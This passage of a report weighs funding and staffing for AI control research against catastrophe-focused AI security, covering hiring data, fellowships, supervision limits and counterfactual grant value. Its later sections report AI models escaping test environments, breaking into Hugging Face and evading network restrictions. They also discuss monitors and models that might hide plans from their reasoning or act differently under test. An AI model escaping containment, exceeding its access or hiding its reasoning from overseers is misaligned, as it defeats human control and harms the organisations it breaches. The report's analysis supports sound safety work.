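Recruiters can also change some of these fractions. They can't quickly increase the number of engineers with ten years' experience of defending a hyperscale cloud, but a good offer can attract people who weren't looking for a job. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents expected to stay with their employer for the next two years. Counting the other 34% as open to an offer, instead of just the 18% who were already looking, raises the final figure from 210 to about 390. Persuading 20% of them to choose catastrophe-focused work, instead of the 10% assumed in the table, would double it again. Training many beginners would increase the top row of the table but have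 almost no effect on the bottom row for several years.

Ordinary security work at an AI company doesn't require a background in national security or a special interest in catastrophe. Without those two rows, the same illustrative fractions leave about 42,000 people, which ought to be enough for a handful of companies. These companies can hire from the wider profession for SL2, RAND's level for defending against capable individual hackers, and for much of SL3, which covers criminal gangs and insiders. The shortage begins at SL4, where the attacker is a state.

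### What AI companies advertise for

The 80,000 Hours job board gives some idea of demand. In an analysis of 3,654 AI safety and security jobs posted there between March 2023 and March 2026, 683 (18.7%) had information security as a skill tag. Among the 645 postings from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7%) had the tag, more than had software engineering (39.2%) or research (37.1%).

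Those six companies account for almost half of the information security tags. Information security's share falls to about 12% across the rest of the board. Universities are an exception at 19.7%, and security is not among the most common tags for nonprofits or public institutions. This makes sense because an organisation without model weights has less for a foreign state to steal.

Of the companies' 314 security postings, 129 also had a software engineering tag and 52 had a research tag. The tags suggest that many of these jobs are for people who build secure systems, which fits Chaver's emphasis on engineers.

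The 48.7% is a share of the jobs that 80,000 Hours chose to list, so it doesn't show that half of all hiring at AI companies is for security. 80,000 Hours chooses jobs that it thinks could do a lot of good, and it has long recommended information security as a career. If it lists most of a company's security vacancies and leaves out most of its sales and product jobs, security will make up much of the sample whatever the company's priorities.

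A tag also doesn't show whether a job was hard to fill. One advert might lead to five hires, or a company might post one job three times because nobody suitable applied, and the data wouldn't distinguish the two. Some vacancies never reach the board. "Information security" covers both engineers who manage staff passwords and those who protect model weights from foreign intelligence services. The analysis shows that AI companies repeatedly advertised for security skills over three years. Demonstrating a shortage would also require the number of qualified applicants per job or the share of vacancies that companies gave up on, and no company publishes either.

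### Why a survey of AI safety employers doesn't mention security

In the 2025 survey that Barnes describes, he and Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, asked 38 people who run leading organisations working on advanced AI which kinds of people were hardest to find. The answers were excellent chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Security specialists aren't on the published list.

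This seems to contradict both the job board and 80,000 Hours' own later claim that security expertise is scarce. The two sources may describe different employers. If most of the 38 lead nonprofits, research groups or policy institutes, they may hire one security person every few years, or none. Barnes doesn't break down the respondents by type of organisation, so this is a guess, but it would fit the low share of security postings outside the AI companies.

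Vacancies can also be common without being hard to fill. A large AI company may advertise for dozens of security engineers and hire most of them from banks, cloud providers and software firms, while a small institute may fail to find the one Mandarin-speaking policy analyst it needs. If security jobs are common but easy to fill, the survey supports the view that the existing profession can supply much of what AI companies need.

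Employers may also fail to notice a shortage. If most leaders in AI safety lack security experience, as 80,000 Hours believes, some won't have created the security posts their organisations ought to have, so they won't report difficulty filling them. Chaver's argument is largely about needs of this sort. She began with five problems and asked what skills would solve them, much as ISC2 asks its members how many colleagues they would need to be properly secure. Her answer may be right, but like ISC2's gap, it includes work that no employer has yet advertised.

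Timing may also explain some of the difference. The survey took place in 2025, before Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks in April 2026 and American adverts for AI security engineers tripled. Employers who had no trouble finding security staff in 2025 could be struggling now. Barnes's newsletter also names only four kinds of hard-to-find people, and security staff might have been fifth on a longer list.

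The explanation based on different employers has the most evidence. AI companies clearly want security engineers, but Chaver says that outside them, the technical organisations that should be turning security proposals into working systems often don't exist. An engineer with the right experience who wants to build SL5 defences without joining an AI company may therefore find very few places to apply.

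## Where do control researchers come from, and what limits their number?

Nobody has published a count of where today's control researchers used to work. Job adverts and fellowship records are the next best evidence, because they show whom employers want and how many applicants they turn away. People who can program and train models are fairly easy to find, but control is short of people who can choose a good research question, work on it without much help and supervise others.

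### The skills

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specialises in control, wants technical staff with experience in both machine learning and software engineering. According to its job advert *Member of Technical Staff*, they call language models through APIs and run experiments on Redwood's own hardware. They also have to think through how an AI might cause harm, analyse possible countermeasures and explain their findings.

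Testing whether monitoring software would catch a misbehaving AI agent requires three skills. Researchers need software engineering to build a mock company and keep hundreds of test runs going, and machine learning to train a stand-in for the misbehaving AI. They also have to think like attackers, because a monitor tested only against clumsy attacks will seem more reliable than it is.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, wants a similar mixture. Its job advert *Research Scientist Control* describes fine-tuning open models into efficient monitors, building AI agents that investigate logs, and improving both using the results of simulated attacks. Apollo asks for at least two years of empirical research and expects the recruit to follow new work on security flaws in code.

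MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, has compared the applicants whom mentors ranked for its summer 2026 cohort with those they passed over (*A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*). In the 13 "streams" (mentors or groups of mentors) working on control and oversight, software engineering and soft skills best predicted selection, with standardised coefficients of 0.49 and 0.46. The coefficients for research skills (0.25) and machine-learning engineering (0.23) were about half as large. A6's text says that these streams weighted mathematics strongly negatively, but its table gives mathematics a small positive coefficient, so that result is best ignored.

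Machine-learning skill still matters for these places. Before mentors saw the applicants, MATS removed weaker ones using a score that gave machine-learning engineering more weight than software engineering. Most of the remaining applicants could probably run a basic experiment, so mentors chose between them on other grounds.

### The routes in

An engineer or researcher with a machine-learning job can apply directly. In an advert for safety researchers, Anthropic asks for significant experience in software, machine learning or research engineering, plus some contribution to empirical AI research. It treats published papers as a bonus.

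A doctorate helps because it provides practice in research, but many people try to enter without one. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that in the cohort before summer 2026, 35% of applicants were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. The reported doctoral share fell to 8% in summer 2026, but that cohort's percentages add up to only about 75%, so missing answers may explain much of the fall. These figures cover applicants in every subject, not only control.

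Fellowships suit people who have the technical basics but no record in AI safety. SPAR takes the least time. It is a part-time programme that pairs beginners with mentors for 5 to 20 hours a week and doesn't require research experience. Its spring 2026 list of 137 projects includes some on control. MATS runs full-time for ten weeks, after which promising fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of those who apply get one. A group of Anthropic mentors at MATS covers control among other topics, and MATS says their fellows often end up at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

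People can also move into control work from within AI companies. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety in late 2025, it found that frontier companies separate safety research from the engineering that puts safety measures into products. The companies fill the engineering jobs largely from their existing staff, who already know their systems. A company that wants to monitor its own coding agents may therefore give the job to an engineer from another team, and the move wouldn't appear in data from fellowships or job boards.

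### Is control short of machine-learning expertise?

AI control research recruits from a large profession, although a common explanation for the field's small size is that the machine-learning experts it needs are scarce. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimate in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* that about 519,000 people in the United States develop AI systems. CyberSeek counted 1.1 million American cybersecurity workers in 2023, only about twice as many.

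CSET's estimate is narrower than most because it covers only people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, and leaves out those who just use AI tools at work. An older CSET method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million. For the new estimate, Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a program to recognise AI development jobs from the duties in job adverts. They found 331,445 adverts for such jobs in 2025, about 0.8% of all American job adverts. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of adverts that involved AI development by the number of people employed, then added up the results.

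This last step assumes that the jobs people already hold resemble the jobs employers advertise, which nobody has tested directly for AI work. The program also did well when tested, but on only 108 adverts. Even a large error in the estimate might not change the comparison, though, because control's established groups have only about 40 researchers. If one in 10,000 of these AI developers moved into control, the field would more than double.

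Many of the 519,000 couldn't do control research immediately. The most common occupations are data scientist and data engineer, and the total includes managers. Someone who predicts customer demand for a supermarket may never have trained a language model. Suppose only one in 20 could run a serious experiment on a language model. That would still leave about 26,000 people, or 650 for every established control researcher.

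The skills employers say they lack have also changed. In 2024, according to *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, a report based on 31 interviews, the largest AI companies badly wanted experienced experimenters with machine-learning backgrounds to clear a backlog of experiments. By late 2025, the people MATS interviewed still valued deeper technical training and preferred researchers who could run experiments quickly. But MATS concluded that the hardest skill to find was "research taste", the ability to identify promising questions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

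Coding test results support the same conclusion. Across three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated fellows' work. This may be partly because everyone admitted could already code well, but it still suggests that extra programming ability doesn't make one fellow more useful than another.

Many people already trying to enter AI safety are interested in control. Of the 804 applicants who reached the final stage of selection for MATS's summer 2026 cohort, 627 applied to at least one control or oversight stream, and mentors ranked 59 of them. Applicants could choose several streams, so applying to one doesn't prove a strong preference for control. But mentors had more than ten applicants for each one they ranked, which suggests that a lack of interest isn't the field's main problem. If interest is lacking, it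 is more likely to be among the hundreds of thousands of AI developers who have never applied to a safety programme.

### How many people fellowships train

A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships during the year, three to four times the number of full-time technical safety researchers McAleese counted in 2025. In their own research, which was still unpublished, the reviewer also found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is somewhat less selective, with 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%) for summer 2026, according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

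Such selective programmes probably reject many people who could do the work. MATS found that applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. According to the spring review, many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for.

No one has published the share of all fellowship places that go to control. The best figures come from MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, in which MATS assigned 24 of 77 fellows (31%) and 11 of 38 mentors (29%) to "oversight and control". In summer 2026, control and oversight accounted for 13 of the 34 streams (38%) that MATS included in its analysis of empirical research. These shares are all upper limits for control, because "oversight" includes research on supervising AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone.

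Even so, the numbers are large for such a small field. If 30% of MATS's 126 offers for summer 2026 went to control and oversight, that would be about 38 people, nearly as many as work in all of control's established groups. MATS now plans three cohorts a year.

Not everyone who finishes a fellowship gets a job in the field. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety, and LASR Labs, a London programme, reports that 90% of its alumni went on to work on AI safety or security. Both programmes are respected, and their alumni probably do better than most fellows. MATS has more detailed data from its 2025 alumni survey, but it warns that the survey was voluntary and attracted the more engaged and successful alumni, so the data doesn't settle how many fellows find such jobs.

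The 80% figure can't hold across all 2026 fellows if "work on AI safety" means a full-time research job. That would mean 1,600 to 2,000 new researchers in one year, when even generous estimates put the whole technical field at about 1,500 people. Some fellows will return to a doctorate, work in policy or take another fellowship, but many must be competing for a small number of jobs.

### Why employers don't hire more of them

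The people MATS interviewed described a shortage of supervisors. AI safety is a young field, so few people have led research in it, and each of them can supervise only a limited number of junior researchers well. An organisation may therefore have enough money to hire more juniors but nobody to teach them. It gives its few places to people who can work alone and contribute straight away, usually experienced researchers. The beginners it rejects miss the experience they would need to supervise others later.

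This makes a hiring mistake serious, since a recruit who needs constant help takes up a senior researcher's time. Employers therefore rely on people they trust. MATS found that the strongest point in a candidate's favour was having worked directly with the employer or with a respected colleague who would vouch for them. Academic references counted for little, because professors tend to praise all their students highly. Some employers also thought three months of a fellowship was too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision.

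Other evidence on hiring fits this account. In *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, by the training organisation BlueDot, more than ten hiring managers said they struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently. In June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* classified 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organisations. Only 6%, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample includes posts such as chief of staff, so it reflects hiring in AI safety as a whole better than hiring for control research.

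Few senior researchers work on control. MATS lists at least five mentors from Redwood, including its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, and its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. McAleese counted ten technical safety staff at Redwood in 2025. Unless Redwood has grown a lot since then, much of its research staff is already teaching people outside the organisation.

Mentor applications to MATS for winter 2024–25 count somewhat against the argument that supervision is scarce. 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted about 223 fellows, but MATS had planned for only 80. In oversight and control, 18 people applied to mentor and 11 were accepted. Many researchers were evidently willing to supervise, and the size of the fellowship limited how many could.

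Much of the conflict disappears if the two kinds of supervision differ. A MATS mentor supervises a fellow for a few months, with an office and research managers provided by the programme, whereas an employer needs someone who can guide a new colleague for years. MATS's expert advisers also rated some would-be mentors too low to accept. Still, the episode shows that "not enough mentors" can mean not enough money or places, which are easier to fix. In its interviews, MATS found a similar problem at some larger organisations, where internal headcount limits blocked hiring even though teams had room for more people.

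### How supervision limits growth

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how quickly a field can grow when supervision is the only limit. The field starts with 40 people, half senior and half junior. Each senior researcher can supervise one junior, and a junior takes four years to become senior.

During the first year, five of the 20 juniors become senior. The field then has 25 seniors, who can supervise 25 juniors. Fifteen of the original juniors still need supervision, so there is room for only ten recruits, however many people apply. The field grows from 40 people to 50.

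If the seniors always fill their places and nobody leaves, the growth rate follows a simple rule:

maximum growth per year = juniors per senior ÷ years to become senior

With one junior per senior and four years of training, this gives 25%. The table shows how that percentage changes when either number changes. Every row starts with 40 people and no spare supervision.

| Juniors per senior | Years to become senior | Maximum growth per year | People after three years |
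|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 57 |
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 78 |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 135 |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 135 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 320 |

Doubling the number of juniors each senior can train has the same effect as halving the training time. Departures slow growth, so if two of the original 20 seniors left for other fields in the first year, growth would fall from 25% to 15%.

The 25% case is close to the 21 to 26% a year that McAleese's figures suggest for technical AI safety as a whole. This doesn't prove that supervision limits growth, since a shortage of money could produce the same rate. The supervision argument also needs care, because a field in which each senior could properly train two juniors in four years would more than triple in three years. Supervision can explain slow growth only if seniors have time for about one junior each, if training takes many years, or if many people leave. Control's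 mentors at MATS averaged 2.2 fellows each in winter 2024–25, but only for the length of the programme.

Organisations can also supervise more juniors with the same senior researchers by using research managers, who help juniors plan their work and notice when they are stuck. These managers don't need to be outstanding researchers, and MATS considers them essential to the field's growth. If they took over half of the routine guidance, a senior researcher might be able to supervise two juniors instead of one.

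The quickest way to relax the limit is to hire people who are already senior. In the example, hiring five experienced outsiders who could supervise from their first day would bring the field to 60 people after one year instead of 50, because the field could also add one junior for each of them.

### Can security professionals fill the gap?

Security is an obvious source of experienced outsiders. 80,000 Hours thinks cybersecurity professionals already have the right skills for control. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, gave reasons for a similar view in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* (2024), which argues that many of his colleagues should move into control. He pointed out that people have long worked on stopping insiders from stealing data and on keeping national secrets from leaking. He compared an AI company that relies on alignment alone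 to a hedge fund that hires loyal staff but lets them carry its trading strategies home on a USB stick, when any sensible fund would also restrict what they could take.

Xu added that established security professionals could judge whether a control proposal was convincing, whereas alignment has no comparable profession to consult. If he is right, they could help with the shortage of senior judgement before running any experiments themselves. For instance, they could review a proposed safeguard and spot a way around it that a machine-learning researcher had missed.

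He also thought that AI changes the problem enough to need fresh work. The advice from 80,000 Hours that recruits can learn about AI on the job covers the whole of AI security, and control research asks for more. Judging by the adverts from Redwood and Apollo, a security engineer who wanted to do it would have to learn:

- how to fine-tune a language model, well enough to build a monitor or a stand-in for a misaligned AI
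- how to design an experiment with proper comparisons, and tell a real improvement from random variation between runs
- how language models behave under test, including when they might act differently because they recognise the test
- how to write up results so that other researchers can check and extend them

The second item may be the biggest change of habit. A penetration tester succeeds by finding one way into a system, but a control researcher often has to estimate how frequently a safeguard would fail against an AI that could try repeatedly.

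An experienced engineer might also find changing careers harder than learning the technical material. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a study of career changers, includes 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Someone who has led a security team for ten years may have to accept a junior research post, and has no reference from the small group of people control employers trust.

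A security engineer could contribute early to the permissions, logging and incident response that a company needs for its AI agents, and could supervise juniors doing the same work. The MATS data partly supports this, since software engineering helped people applying to control streams more than machine-learning engineering did. But the same engineer couldn't teach a new researcher how to run a language-model experiment, so each group that hired such an engineer would still need someone who could.

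## Who would fund and do this work without philanthropists?

AI companies pay for most everyday security because a theft or a leak would cost them money. Since the summer of 2026, when AI systems from two of these companies broke into other organisations' computers, they have also spent much more on monitoring their own models. They have less reason to pay for defences against the most capable states, or for research on AI systems that deliberately hide what they are doing. Donors who fund either are less likely to be paying for work that would have happened anyway.

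### The counterfactual discount

A grant is worth less if a company or government would soon have paid for the same work. Suppose a donor pays for software that detects when an AI agent copies files it shouldn't, and an AI company would have built the same software a year later. The donor has bought only one year of earlier protection, however good the software is. The counterfactual discount is the part of a project's value that would have existed without the grant.

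A simple formula gives the part that remains:

share of value the grant adds = (1 − p) + p × d ÷ T

Here p is the chance that somebody else would have paid for the work, d is how many years later the work would then have been finished, and T is how many years it stays useful. The first term covers cases where nobody else would have paid, and the second covers cases where the grant only makes the work happen sooner. The table uses illustrative numbers for a project that stays useful for four years.

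| Chance that somebody else would have paid | Delay without the grant | Share of value the grant adds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 months | 21% |
| 90% | 2 years | 55% |
| 20% | 6 months | 83% |
| 20% | 2 years | 90% |

A donor can do a lot of good by funding work that a company would almost certainly pay for eventually, if the company would be slow to do it. Work that stays useful for only two years has no value if the company finishes it two years late. 80,000 Hours warns that a person's work in AI security may not stay useful for long.

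The formula assumes the company would have produced the same thing. But a company may keep its version private, while a grant can pay for something every developer can use. The formula also leaves out what the company does with the money it saves, which might go to another safety project or to training the next model faster.

### Why companies pay for security, and where they stop

The main commercial reason to protect a model is that it is a very expensive trade secret. Lahav and Nevo argue that rapid AI progress has made such secrets more valuable and so strengthened the business case for guarding them. A company that loses its customers' data may also lose contracts and face lawsuits.

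These motives can be strong enough to interrupt other work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a drive to strengthen the company's defences that began in early April, months before it knew of any break-ins by its own models. Anthropic put the drive ahead of research where necessary and temporarily moved staff to it from other teams. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was now capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Donor funding for any of this work would have changed very little.

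Companies lack a financial reason to pay for some worthwhile security measures when most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose a theft by a foreign state would cost a company $2 billion in lost sales and cost everyone else $20 billion through cyberattacks and other misuse. A security programme that makes the theft ten percentage points less likely is worth $200 million to the company and $2.2 billion to everyone together. If the programme costs $500 million, the company would lose money by buying it, even though the world would gain.

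Legal liability could narrow this gap by making the company pay for harm to others. But victims would have to trace an attack back to the stolen model, and a large enough catastrophe would cost more than the company could pay.

Customers can't close the gap either, because they can't tell whether a company would withstand an attack by a state. Lahav and Nevo give the example of a technique for reading information from the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. A researcher published it in 1985, but several governments had been using it since the Second World War. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can't check which is safe from the techniques that governments keep secret today, so being safer doesn't help either supplier win the contract.

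According to Lahav and Nevo, many AI developers worry about what it would take to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale, or even SL3 or SL4, and about how much productivity they would lose. Some leading developers are in effect startups whose product has to be available worldwide over the internet, so they are harder to defend than a weapons laboratory and have less time and money to spend on security.

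### Who is preparing for SL5?

Private motives are weakest at SL5, RAND's security level for defending against the most capable states. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, says AI companies fall short of SL5 and probably won't reach it by default before AI systems can automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force began as a project inside this American charity and is trying to change that. It brought together about 50 people, including data centre operators, chip suppliers, national security officials, and decision-makers and security staff from AI companies.

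The Task Force aims to let American developers switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, though it doesn't expect companies to adopt it immediately. Switching that quickly would be impossible without preparation, because secure buildings and specialised hardware take years to plan and build. A company has little reason to pay for a defence it may never use, but it might want one urgently after a major theft or a government order. The preparation is therefore a good fit for charitable money.

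The project has since moved closer to the companies. Lisa Thiergart, who led the Task Force with Philip Reiner, now runs the organisation Security Level 5. According to MATS, her team has written an SL5 standard and is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier AI companies, and more than 100 specialists have contributed. 80,000 Hours gives the organisation as an example of a for-profit or startup that works directly with these companies. If the companies later pay for its designs, that won't mean the early charitable work was unnecessary, because there was nothing to buy until someone had done that work.

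Research from outside the companies has led to company spending before. Chaver writes that RAND's report on model weights became a voluntary industry standard, and that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw on it. She also cites research on checking where AI chips are located. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was the first to promote the idea publicly. The US government's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Research like this still deserves credit when it leads a company to pay for the next stage.

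Commercial security firms can do some of the remaining work. Chaver's example is Irregular, a startup that intends to develop and sell security technology. She likes this model because a startup has to persuade companies to use what it builds, whereas a policy institute can publish a good proposal that nobody adopts. But a startup needs customers now, and she warns that what they currently want is far from SL5. She thinks startups help most when a partial improvement is useful on its own and early sales make the eventual solution cheaper or better.

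80,000 Hours describes security as a crowded market in which very few firms work on AI control or defence against state attackers. It expects demand to grow as the leading AI companies get bigger and new security policies take effect. That growth would increase the discount on future grants for this work, because more of it would be funded without philanthropists.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, one of RAND's authors, proposes that the state take responsibility for reaching SL5 through a national effort. This follows from the economics, since protection against foreign states is usually funded as national defence. Until a government takes up such a plan, SL5 depends on donors and on companies that choose to go beyond their commercial interest.

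### Would anyone outside AI safety pay for control?

In January 2026, Chaver wrote that people outside the AI safety community were "highly unlikely" to work on securing computer systems against rogue AI. She added that the problem was somewhat outside the range of ideas that policymakers took seriously. If she was right, funders should discount the value of control work only slightly for the chance that others would do it anyway.

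Her claim is about who would do the work, though, and many people in the AI safety community work at AI companies, so a company could fund a lot of control work without proving her wrong. That funding would still matter to a donor, because company money replaces a grant just as well whether or not the company's staff belong to that community.

Companies were already paying for some of this work before the summer. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its models in many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it also monitored a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. But it did not run these monitors on the cybersecurity tests in July, when its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.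 OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The gap was partly between customers and internal tests, which OpenAI had not given the protections it uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A commercial motive would lead a company to protect its products first, although testers also have a good reason to remove safeguards, which is to learn what a model can do without them.

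### What the companies did after the incidents

The incident changed OpenAI's spending within weeks. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, put its largest planned run on hold, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

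OpenAI estimates that monitoring models takes about 20% as much computing power as running them. It says the cost of its new security measures and the research delays they cause are large, but gives no dollar figure.

When a company spends money on AI security, it often makes progress on AI control as well, and vice versa, because some measures serve both. For example, a network that blocks unapproved connections works against a foreign spy as well as a misbehaving model. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers both fields. Its section on hardening research infrastructure is ordinary security engineering, and its section on monitoring models' reasoning is close to control. The plan also has sections on improving alignment and responding to incidents.

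OpenAI also needed outside help, so it asked METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research to analyse the models' behaviour, though only for the week from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their analysis ran to 91 pages. OpenAI could commission it quickly because both organisations already existed, and Redwood had spent years working on control as a nonprofit. A company that starts paying for this work only after an accident depends on someone else having already trained the experts.

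Anthropic responded similarly. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an outside tester left an internet connection open. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its own training. It then built software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person, and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. Anthropic has also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to isolating and continuously monitoring their tests, so they now have to meet some of the same costs.

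Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest incident, which happened in April, according to a later letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In the formula's terms, the chance that companies would pay for better monitoring was high, but the delay depended on when an accident happened and who reported it.

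### From emergency repairs to regular duties

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes permanent rules under which structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. These documents, called safety cases, give a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI calls safety cases for frontier AI training an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

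OpenAI's training safety guidelines would give some managers new work. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. Performance reviews for managers in charge of training would cover the safety case and any incident response. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines call for tamper-proof records of what agents do and a live monitoring system that can pause a run. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

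OpenAI had another incident shortly before it published the guidelines. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also covers the internal and external use of models. IT之家 reports that the company accepts that safety cases will slow its releases, and has built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

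Firms that sell to AI developers have also taken an interest. The day before OpenAI's guidelines became public, Nvidia released an open-source platform for keeping agents inside their test environments, The Indian Express reports. Nvidia also started the Open Secure AI Alliance after the Hugging Face incident. More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, Samsung and Cloudflare, have joined and plan to write protective standards for AI agents, according to *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* in the Russian magazine Профиль.

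Chaver's prediction now looks too strong for practical work on containing and monitoring agents. Few of those 100 organisations belong to the AI safety community, and most have customers who will want agents to stay contained. A donor who funds another general-purpose monitoring tool in 2027 should expect to add much less than the tool's full value, because someone else would probably have funded a similar one.

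Her prediction holds up better for research on AI systems that try to deceive their overseers. OpenAI's monitors would have worked in July largely because the models wrote out their plans in words that another program could read. A control researcher also has to consider a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning, or behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The companies are aware of this, and the September guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and preventing automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it. But the summer's accidents created a more urgent demand to stop behaviour the companies had already seen than to study behaviour that nobody has yet caught.

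Companies also find it hard to check their own work independently. A manager who reviews a safety case works for a company that wants the training run to go ahead. Outside researchers can test the safeguards without that pressure if their income doesn't depend on the developer.

Competition could also reduce the companies' own spending. On 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, and gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as one reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, the Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training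 for new frontier models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any incident. Both companies have accepted delays of a few weeks, but it is less clear that either would accept delays of years if its rivals didn't.

### What governments pay for and require

The British government funds control research. Its AI Security Institute employs a control team and set up a fund that gives academics and nonprofits grants of up to £200,000, enough to employ two researchers for a year if each costs, say, £100,000. Some control researchers who can't get money from philanthropists could therefore get it from the government, although they would compete with people working on other safety problems.

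Chaver expects American government money to go mainly to a different problem, the use of AI in cyberattacks. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, already works on securing critical infrastructure and AI-written code, two areas outside her shortlist. The SL5 Task Force planned to draft proposals for research partnerships with agencies such as DARPA, an early step well before any contract.

Recent laws require the largest AI developers to do some security and control work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires them to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased model weights and manage the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance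 Framework* is meant to meet both laws, and in some cases it covers internal models that might circumvent oversight.

The laws make it likely that every large developer will employ some people on each problem, but neither requires SL5 or any other RAND security level. A developer can describe a moderate standard of security, meet it and still be vulnerable to theft by a state.

Stricter rules may follow. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company supports mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, and state laws until Congress passes those requirements. A binding rule would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of caution, because rivals would have to follow it too. Funders would also have to discount the value of any grant for work the rule required more heavily, because companies would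 be obliged to do that work anyway.

### How much money is involved?

The headcounts give a rough idea of what the two specialised fields cost. At the $100,000 per person that 80,000 Hours uses in its scoring, the 35 to 55 FTEs in catastrophe-focused security cost $3.5 million to $5.5 million a year, and the roughly 40 FTEs at established control groups cost about $4 million. Many of these people live in expensive cities and could earn far more at an AI company, so an illustrative $300,000 each, including overheads, may be more realistic. That gives $10.5 million to $16.5 million for security and $12 million for control. Donors pay only part of these estimated totals, which also include spending by companies and governments.

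The companies' own budgets could be far larger. If a developer spent an illustrative $1 billion a year running the models it monitors, OpenAI's 20% estimate would put its monitoring bill at $200 million, more than 16 times the $12 million for all the established control researchers. But most of that $200 million would pay for computer chips, and a company can buy chips without hiring anyone to find out whether its monitors would catch a model that was trying to fool them.

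## Does a smaller field mean that one more person does more good?

One more person does more good in the smaller of two fields if both are equally important and equally easy to make progress on. AI control research and catastrophe-focused AI security are so close in size that control's smaller size gives it only a slight advantage. The advantage becomes large only if the security count includes everyone who does security work at an AI company, most of whom spend their time on other problems.

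### The argument from headcount

The usual argument assumes that every doubling of a field's staff does the same amount of good, so that going from 10 people to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. A logarithm has this property, so the total value of a field's work is:

value = w × ln(N)

Here N is the number of people, ln is the natural logarithm, and w measures how much good each proportional increase in staff does. The value of one more person is the slope of that curve:

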